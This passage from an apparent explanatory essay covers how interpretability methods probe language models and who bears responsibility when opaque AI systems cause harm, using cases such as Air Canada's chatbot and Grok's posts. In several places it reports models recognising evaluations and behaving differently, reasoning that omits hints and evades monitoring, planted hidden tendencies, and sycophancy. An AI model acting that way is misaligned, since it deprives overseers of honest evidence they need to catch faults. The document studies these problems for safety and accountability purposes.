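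Outsiders can do only part of this for a closed model. ChatGPT users noticed the goblins, and anyone could have counted them in a sample of answers. But calculating the 66.7 percent figure required OpenAI's records of which personality produced each response, and calculating the 76.2 percent figure required the rewards from training. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either figure unless the company shares that data or a law gives someone access to it.

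## How much of a trained model can be read from the inside?

A developer who kept no records of a training run still has the finished model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on a question and read all of its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input, so they are a natural place to look for the reason behind a particular answer.

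Researchers began by studying individual neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. From roughly 2014 to 2020, researchers worked mainly on image models, where some neurons were easy to read. Amodei describes a neuron that responded to cars by drawing on neurons that responded to wheels, provided the wheels were underneath. Neurons in language models were harder to read. Some represented a recognisable word or idea, but the vast majority responded to a mix of apparently unrelated ones.

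### More concepts than neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons instead of its own neuron.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, A, B and C. Concept A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B sets them to (−0.5, 0.87), and C sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the results. When only B is present, the check gives about 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, so a rule that ignores negative values finds the right concept. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and the network can't detect any of them. This works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, and most of the things people write about are absent from any given sentence.

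Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see it react to all three concepts and might conclude that it had no meaning. A network with thousands of neurons can hold far more patterns than it has neurons, and the patterns overlap much less than these three do.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long dictionary, which it learns from many examples. In a common version, its loss is

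loss = squared error of the rewriting + λ × total strength of the patterns used

where λ is a number, chosen by people, that sets how strongly the loss favours short descriptions. In the small example, the activations (−0.5, 0.87) could be 0.5 of the pattern (−1, 0) plus 0.87 of (0, 1), with a total strength of 1.37. They could also be B alone, with a strength of 1. Both are accurate, but B has the lower loss. Researchers call the patterns in the dictionary features.

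Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to help describe them. One stood for "genres of music that express discontent". When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 percent of them. That count is also high, because *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 paper on the work, reports that about 65 percent of the 34 million features in its largest dictionary never became active on a large sample of text, leaving about 12 million that did. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them.

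It is also unclear to what extent the features reflect the model rather than the training of the autoencoder that finds them. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama model, changing only the random seed, and about 30 percent of the features matched. Some of the features an autoencoder finds therefore depend on the random seed used to train it.

### From Dallas to Austin

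A list of active features doesn't explain how they led to an answer. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might answer "Austin" either because the two cities often appear together in its training text or because it first identifies the state as Texas.

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that can tell these apart. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's index of its interpretability papers, describes the method as tracing the "step-by-step" computation behind the response to a single prompt.

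1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons. The substitute consists of sparse features, and it learns to predict what the neurons pass on to later layers.
2. They run the real model on one prompt and note which features are active. They add a correction wherever the substitute is wrong, and they copy the model's attention, the step that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.
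3. With these held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is its strength times a connection weight. A program uses this to draw a graph of the effects that lead to the answer.
4. The program removes weak links, and a person groups similar features and labels the groups.
5. The researchers change some of the features in the real model to see if the answer changes as the graph predicts.

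In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more probable. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model probably used both routes.

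Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas one. Even on short prompts, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph covers only one output token, so at two hours per graph, a 400-token answer would take 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks.

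Some of what remains unexplained is in the corrections, which nobody can read. Without them, the substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Copying the attention also leaves unexplained why the model attended to one word and not another. In July 2025, Anthropic extended the method to cover some of this and published a toy example in which a substitute of this kind gave the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original network's.

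A feature's label can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to similar text about green and made green-related tokens more probable. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern web designers' colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

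The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten such groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw the text that activated each feature most strongly. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was given information about which later features each one was connected to. In hard cases like these, inferring a cause from a feature's description alone is therefore little better than guessing.

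### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, challenged the reason for building such dictionaries. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field, including Cammarata himself, had misread the evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

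Cammarata retrained that model with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version at least 99 percent were. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves had one main job and 7 percent had two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job.

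Shone and Dunlap (2026) have since found more systematic support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it made the token "John" more probable, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

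Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that a model needs few of its neurons at a time. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active experts of each layer, the loss rose by 2.9 percent. These figures came from one model, but inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

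That result matters more for accountability than whether each neuron has one job. Søgaard argued that size alone is enough to make a network opaque, and a larger model that uses twenty times as many neurons per token is harder to follow even if every neuron has a clear label. The 2.9 percent rise is also an average, which could include rare answers that depended on the missing neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. If that is right, researchers could read individual neurons and still have trouble following the signals between them.

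The reception has been mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because it is possible to know the main function of most parts of a model but very little about what they do together.

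### Watching structures form

The same methods work on checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can also study how a model's internal structure develops. This is directly relevant to the opacity of training, the difficulty of explaining how the data produced the weights.

The best-known example is the induction head, a part of the attention mechanism that continues repeated text. If a document contains "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and later "Mary Lee", an induction head makes "Pfeiffer" more probable as the next word. This takes two parts in successive layers. The first labels each token with the token before it, so "Pfeiffer" carries the label "Lee". The second finds an earlier token whose label matches the current token and copies that earlier token.

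In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text and the loss curve had a visible bump. Models with a single layer, which cannot form these heads, showed no similar change. The evidence that the heads caused the improvement was strong for small models, but for larger ones it was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

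Examining a network's internals can also show that a seemingly sudden change was gradual. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied grokking, the late and sudden jump in a network's score on new examples, in a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. They found that the finished network turned the numbers into angles and combined them. Earlier checkpoints showed that this mechanism had been growing steadily long before the score on new examples rose, and that the score jumped only as the network lost its memorised answers.

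Developmental interpretability is a research programme that studies how structure forms during training. It tries to find the important moments without knowing in advance which mechanism to look for. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated, at points throughout training, how much they could disturb a small language model's weights before its loss rose. This measure rose and fell in stages while the loss went steadily down. The stages matched changes in the model, which first learned common pairs of words, then learned longer phrases, and then formed induction heads.

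Cammarata also watched individual neurons change during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would seem to respond to unrelated things, but its history makes the connection obvious.

Studying checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, has made modest progress on the opacity of training. It shows what formed in the network and when, but seldom identifies the training examples responsible. Most of the clearest cases come from very small networks, and all of them depend on checkpoints that many developers delete.

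### From full understanding to practical tests

In April 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would reveal lying, a drive for power and other faults. He cited an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden tendency to exploit a loophole and four other teams had to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The team that failed could only ask the model questions, while the others had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped.

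By the end of that year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, one of the leading groups, had given up on full understanding as its main goal. Nanda (2025) explained why in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent the first half of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and he felt he had learned little from this. The team then began to test the autoencoders on practical tasks. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

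One tool for studying a model's internals is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. Another is the steering vector, the difference between two sets of activations. Suppose two neurons have activations of (2, 5) when a prompt describes a test and (2, 1) when it describes a real user. The steering vector is then (0, 4), and subtracting it from the model's activations makes the model act more as if the user were real.

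Nanda's main example uses this method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic subtracted a vector of this kind, which made the tests informative again. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda's team, recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, Nanda hoped to pick up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time and fill the gaps with other methods.

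Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now investigates why models misbehaved in particular incidents and looks for misbehaviour that is not visible in their text.

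A newer tool translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from that description. The better the reconstruction, the higher the reward for both. When they applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test even when its written output didn't mention one. In exercises with deliberately misaligned models, AI agents that had the tool did better than agents without it.

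However, the training directly rewards explanations only for letting a model rebuild the activations, not for being true. An explanation could include a plausible but false claim that helps the model do this or makes no difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods, and a developer who relied on the explanations would need to do the same.

Finding a problem this way can still take a lot of reading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or other things irrelevant to safety. Averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation cuts the number sharply. A model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better complete description 77 percent of the time. But averaging lost some detail, and the averaged features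 were enough to identify the right turn among ten only 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the full set.

As of late 2026, no published result shows that interpretability reliably detects most model problems. Whether it meets that goal is also hard to test, since nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers can count the flaws they plant, but those may be easier to find than flaws that training produces by accident.

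### Asking the model

Asking a model why it gave an answer is much easier than examining its internals, but its explanation may not describe what it computed. The explanation is more text from the same weights, and training has mostly rewarded text that people find convincing. In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model added 36 and 59 using one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in its training text.

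A reasoning model's written reasoning is more useful because the answer can depend on it, but it is still incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Google's run with the misplaced penalty shows that training can make such omissions more common.

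The problem seems to be worse in newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models have some access to their own activations. In an October 2025 study, Anthropic inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the concept about 20 percent of the time with the best settings. Reports that are correct so rarely may give an investigator a lead, but they can't replace checking the activations.

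### One answer and a whole model

Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee, and the developer has saved the conversation and the weights. An investigator could rerun the conversation and might find that features for a different type of account were active. If suppressing them corrected the fee, and suppressing unrelated features did not, that would be good evidence that the model had confused the two account types. The explanation would be incomplete, because much of the computation would remain unread and another pathway might have contributed to the error. But the evidence could be enough for the bank to decide what to fix and which other customers to check.

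Inspecting a whole model from the inside can reveal a problem but cannot rule out others. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the models' answers could easily have missed. The neurons studied also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. However, they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they cannot replace ordinary monitoring.

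All these methods require the activations. A bank that rents access to a closed model normally receives only the text it produces, so the bank would have to ask the developer to investigate.

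## Does opacity excuse those who build or deploy a model?

Suppose the developer investigates and still can't explain why the bank's chatbot quoted the wrong fee. The customer has lost money, but both companies can truthfully say that none of their employees wrote the answer or knew it was coming. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it may be unjust to hold anyone responsible in cases like this.

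His argument starts from the premise that people are responsible for what happened only if they had control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual gives the operator this control by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

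Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. The building's owner didn't choose this behavior either. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and he called the result a responsibility gap. He also thought that society could not avoid the problem by giving up such machines, because it needs them for tasks that simpler programs can't do.

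### Control and foresight

Much of this argument is about machines that keep learning after their owners install them. Most chatbots' weights stay fixed between updates, so a developer can test the same model that the public will use. Users can still type anything they like, but the company decides when to change the weights and can change them back. It can therefore stop a behaviour that it can't explain. For example, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, without being sure which part of it was at fault.

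Whether an error was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Suppose a bank's chatbot gets one in 1,000 questions about fees wrong and answers 20,000 of them a month. The bank can't predict which customers will get a wrong answer, but it should expect about 20 wrong answers a month. If the errors are independent, the probability of a month without any is about one in 500 million.

Matthias considered this reply in a footnote. He wrote that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help decide who is responsible. But people are often to blame for harm they could foresee only as a statistical risk. A restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight is to blame when customers fall ill, even though it didn't know which ones would.

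His argument is stronger for kinds of failure that nobody had seen before. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, few developers would have thought to look for it. A company that released an affected model in 2024 after careful testing would have had a fairly good excuse, but a company that released one now would not. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, note that software errors that once seemed inevitable can come to count as negligence when tools and professional norms improve.

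Matthias also allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts at all if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers. He called this "a different point", but it may be the main one for someone who has suffered harm, because people decided to sell the system and decided what to tell the buyer. Matthias added that there might have been no safer alternative. That may be true of a vehicle exploring Mars, but a bank can publish its fees on a web page instead, so the claim that society needs a learning system has to be checked for each use.

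### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had described a similar problem in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, but she regarded it as something people could fix. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, restate her argument and apply it to machine learning. On the account of blame that she used, a person is to blame for a harm if that person's faulty action caused it. She worried that computers would make it easy for everyone involved to avoid answering for harm, and she identified four barriers to accountability:

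- Many hands: so many people and organisations contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose action caused the harm.
- Bugs: if everyone treats errors as a natural hazard of software, no error looks like anyone's fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: once people have blamed the machine, they stop looking for the person.
- Ownership without liability: companies own their software but disclaim responsibility for it in the terms of service.

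The wrong bank fee could involve all four. One company may have trained the model, another may run it on its servers, a contractor may have connected it to the price list, and the bank may have written the system prompt. Each can blame the others. But working out who supplied the price list requires contracts and records, not an interpretation of the model's weights.

Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through reused models "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". This is too optimistic if it means tracing an answer to particular training examples, because attribution methods have done badly over full pretraining runs. It is much more plausible as a claim about tracing which organisation contributed which part. One party's blame also doesn't have to reduce another's. If the contractor supplied an old price list and the bank never tested the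 chatbot, both did something wrong.

Machine learning has made the excuse about bugs easier to defend, because even a good model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. Out of 1,000 patients, it should get about 60 wrong, and its developers can fairly say they warned of this. If it gets 150 wrong, they can't excuse the extra 90 in the same way. Perhaps nobody can tell which of the 150 errors were the extra ones, or why the network made any of them, but the total is still good evidence that someone chose unsuitable training data, used the system on the wrong patients or failed to monitor it.

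Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death, but it had no intentions. Saying "the algorithm refused the loan" makes the same mistake, because it leaves out the people who gave the algorithm the power to refuse loans.

Accountability also doesn't always require blame. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a regulator or the public. The forum can question and judge the actor and perhaps impose a penalty. A society can decide that a company must answer for a system because the company runs it, can explain it best or can afford to pay. So even if nobody deserves blame for the wrong fee, the bank can owe its customer an account of why it used a chatbot,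 how it tested the chatbot and what it did about earlier complaints.

### The choice to release

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's view as being that the more complex computers become and the less people can control them, the less we can reasonably hold people responsible. Taken literally, this would reward carelessness, because a company could reduce its responsibility by testing less, keeping fewer records and choosing a system it understood less well.

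The computer scientist Joshua Kroll objects to that kind of reasoning in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018). He argues that critics who call a system inscrutable should look at the decision to use it rather than at its mechanism. Whoever puts a system to use has judged it good enough for some purpose, and other people can examine that judgment even if they can't follow the mechanism. He writes that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but society still punishes those who fall below the standard of care for malpractice. Kroll would also call the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

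One of his examples is online advertising. A company may be unable to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but it spends heavily on its advertising system because it has measured the clicks and profits. It therefore has reasons to trust the system, and an outsider can ask whether it measured harm as carefully as revenue.

Kroll overstates how well people can understand these systems. He writes that no system is wholly inscrutable, because its designers' goals and choices are always available. The K2 team has published its choices in great detail, but no one can predict from them when the model will decline to answer. Kroll was also writing about systems built for one task, such as credit scoring. A language model has no single purpose, so its developer cannot show that it is fit for one. The developer can test general abilities and publish known weaknesses, but the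 bank, which chose to let the model answer questions about fees, has to test that use.

His argument is more convincing about responsibility than about understanding. He points out that complicated aviation systems still come with strong safety guarantees. No developer can offer a comparable guarantee for a language model, which is a reason not to use one where lives depend on such a guarantee. It would be strange to expect less from someone who does so anyway because the guarantee is missing.

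Releasing a model isn't blameworthy just because its makers can't fully explain it. No one can fully explain a large neural network, so that standard would rule out using one for anything. Whether a company is to blame depends on what it knew or could have found out at the time, how serious the possible harm was and what it did to limit that harm. If a company tests a model on realistic questions, warns users and responds to complaints, the model may still cause harm that isn't the company's fault.

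### Paying without being at fault

Even then, someone has to bear the loss. Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper, but the law can separate them. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which many countries apply to defective products, the injured person need only show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The manufacturer has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the particular accident.

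Strict liability also gives companies a financial reason to reduce errors. If the 20 wrong answers a month cost customers $50 each, the total monthly loss is $1,000. The bank saves nothing by preventing these errors unless it bears that loss. Under strict liability it does, so any fix that prevents them for less than $1,000 a month is worth making, whether or not an engineer can explain why it works.

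It isn't always clear whether software counts as a product. The Queensborough Community College teaching text *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values* describes a mixed case in which strict liability applies to a program and negligence to the work of adapting it for a client. A bank that buys a model and hires a firm to customise it is in roughly this position, though courts in different countries may treat the case differently.

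Opacity is still a problem under strict liability, because the injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm. This is easy when a chatbot states a wrong fee and the customer has saved the conversation. It is much harder for someone who suspects that a model unfairly ranked her job application below others, since she sees only the rejection. Strict liability also fills only part of Matthias's gap, because it compensates people without establishing that anyone did wrong, and some victims want an admission of wrongdoing more than money.

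### Opaque compared to what?

The people these systems replace can't fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer can give a reason for refusing an application, but she can't describe what happened in her brain, and the reason may be a rationalisation. She may sincerely cite the applicant's income when his untidy clothes influenced her more. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations from machines should be like those people ordinarily give one another, and that a complete account of the machinery would often not help.

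Søgaard asks the same question, "Opaque compared to what?", and answers it with the example of a doctor, Mary. By coincidence, all her sleep apnoea patients have had bushy eyebrows. When Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, sees her about breathing problems at night, she diagnoses sleep apnoea. He suspects that his eyebrows influenced her, but neither Mary nor a medical board can find out whether they did. If a network had made the diagnosis from Eric's photograph, an investigator could change only the eyebrows, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changed. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice, and he is clearly right about this sort of test.

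Doctors have also long relied on drugs that nobody could explain, such as aspirin. A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, and trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

But testing a model for one use doesn't show that it is safe for another. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It gave people with asthma a lower risk than others, which was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Testing the network's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed this danger, so somebody also had to ask how the hospital meant to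 use it.

Others defend a double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should have to be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. One reason for a higher standard is scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects the few hundred people she sees in a year, and an applicant she refuses can try another branch. If every branch uses the same model, trying another branch won't help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. But a mistake that a model makes 10,000 times is easier to detect in the records than 10,000 different mistakes by 500 employees.

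A more common objection is that a person can be questioned and punished. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, replies that punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and a clumsy one, and that we can monitor a computer more closely than any employee and change it more drastically when it goes wrong. This is true when we can find and remove the fault, but correcting a language model may also change its other answers. The fault can also persist, as when OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the setting that had encouraged this was gone.

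Masley's reply also leaves out part of what questioning achieves. When a loan officer says she refused an application because of the applicant's income, she commits herself to that reason. If she approves someone with the same income the next day, her manager can ask her to explain the difference, and if she lies in court, she risks prosecution. A chatbot can produce an equally fluent reason, but that reason commits nobody unless the bank agrees to be bound by it. The threat of a penalty can make the bank's managers more careful but not the model, which is a good reason to direct questions and penalties at the managers.

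The comparison with people supports using some systems that no one can explain, provided they have been well tested for the purpose. But in many legal systems, employers have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even though they can't inspect their employees' brains. So if a model is no more opaque than a human employee, its opacity gives the company using it no better excuse than an employer has.

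### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later told him that the airline did not allow this. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that he claimed $880, the difference between the fares. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled in his favour.

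In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. He answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Low, 2024). The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but it didn't explain why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot.

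The legal test was for negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, this meant that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. None of these elements required an explanation of how the chatbot produced its answer. The airline was negligent because it "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

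No one has shown that this case involved unpredictable AI, though people often cite it as an example. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had given it no information about the nature of the chatbot. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, and the answer may have come from a script that an employee wrote and forgot to update. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. We therefore can't say whether the failure lay in training or in written instructions. The tribunal did establish a human failure to check, and that was enough to decide the case. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and a customer without a record of the conversation would have had a harder time.

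### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, using Microsoft's AI services, to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling users that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in the city.

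Here a language model did produce the errors, and neither the city nor Microsoft has published a full explanation of them. The model may have learned in training that shops can refuse cash, which is true in much of the United States, and applied that rule to New York. Or the software may have given the model the wrong pages from the city's website, or none that answered the question. An investigator with access to the system could test this by giving the model the correct page and asking again.

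The city could have acted without knowing which explanation was right. Its lawyers could have checked the chatbot's answers against the law before the launch. After the report, the city knew about specific errors, but the mayor, Eric Adams, defended the project and left the chatbot online while staff tried to improve it. The Markup reported in January 2026 that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down and had called it "functionally unusable". Opacity may excuse the city for not knowing why the chatbot was wrong about tips in March 2024, but not for continuing to offer legal guidance from a system it knew was unreliable.

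### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI apologised and gave a fairly specific explanation. It said that an update to the software around the model had added old instructions to Grok's prompt and had been active for 16 hours. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts. The company said it had identified the harmful lines by experiment and removed them.

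If this account is correct, the immediate cause was the instructions, along with the posts that users supplied. Unlike the weights, those instructions were text that an engineer could read in a minute. Experiments that remove one line at a time are also better evidence than OpenAI had for its account of the goblins, though outsiders have only xAI's summary of the results.

The company added that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", which overstates the case. The instructions did not mention Hitler, and another model might merely have been rude in response to them. Grok's behavior when told to match an extremist's tone depended on its training, and xAI did not explain the training's role. But people at xAI were responsible for the update whether the instructions or the training mattered more. They released it to the public, and testing it on a few hundred hostile posts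 might well have revealed the problem.

### The school in Minab

The public knows least about the most serious case. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

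Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision about a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

His statement is about whether anyone used Claude to select or check this target, which is a factual question about a past event. Amodei was describing a limit of science when he wrote that nobody knows why a model chooses one word over another. The answer here should be in the records of what the system sent to Claude, what Claude returned and who approved the strike, if the military kept them. Those who hold such records could settle the question without interpreting any weights.

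If the press reports are right, the failure lay in the data supplied and in human decisions. No public evidence shows that training contributed. The records might still show that Claude gave a wrong or misleading answer, and it might be impossible to explain exactly why. That would raise questions about Anthropic's decision to supply the model for such work and about what it told the military about the model's limits. But a wrong answer from Claude would not explain why people ignored warnings, if they did, or show whether anyone checked how old the intelligence was before approving the strike.

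## What can the public demand when a full explanation is not available?

A woman whose bank rejects her loan application may ask why. A writer may ask whether the model behind the decision was trained on her books, and a regulator may ask for proof that someone tested it. None of these requests requires an explanation of every weight, and the law now supports each to some extent.

The public may lack an answer because a company is withholding it, did not keep the records, or never ran the test. Lawmakers can require companies to publish, keep records and run tests, but they can't require anyone to supply an explanation that does not exist.

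### Reasons for one decision

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's creditworthiness too low. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and a second court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to do to comply.

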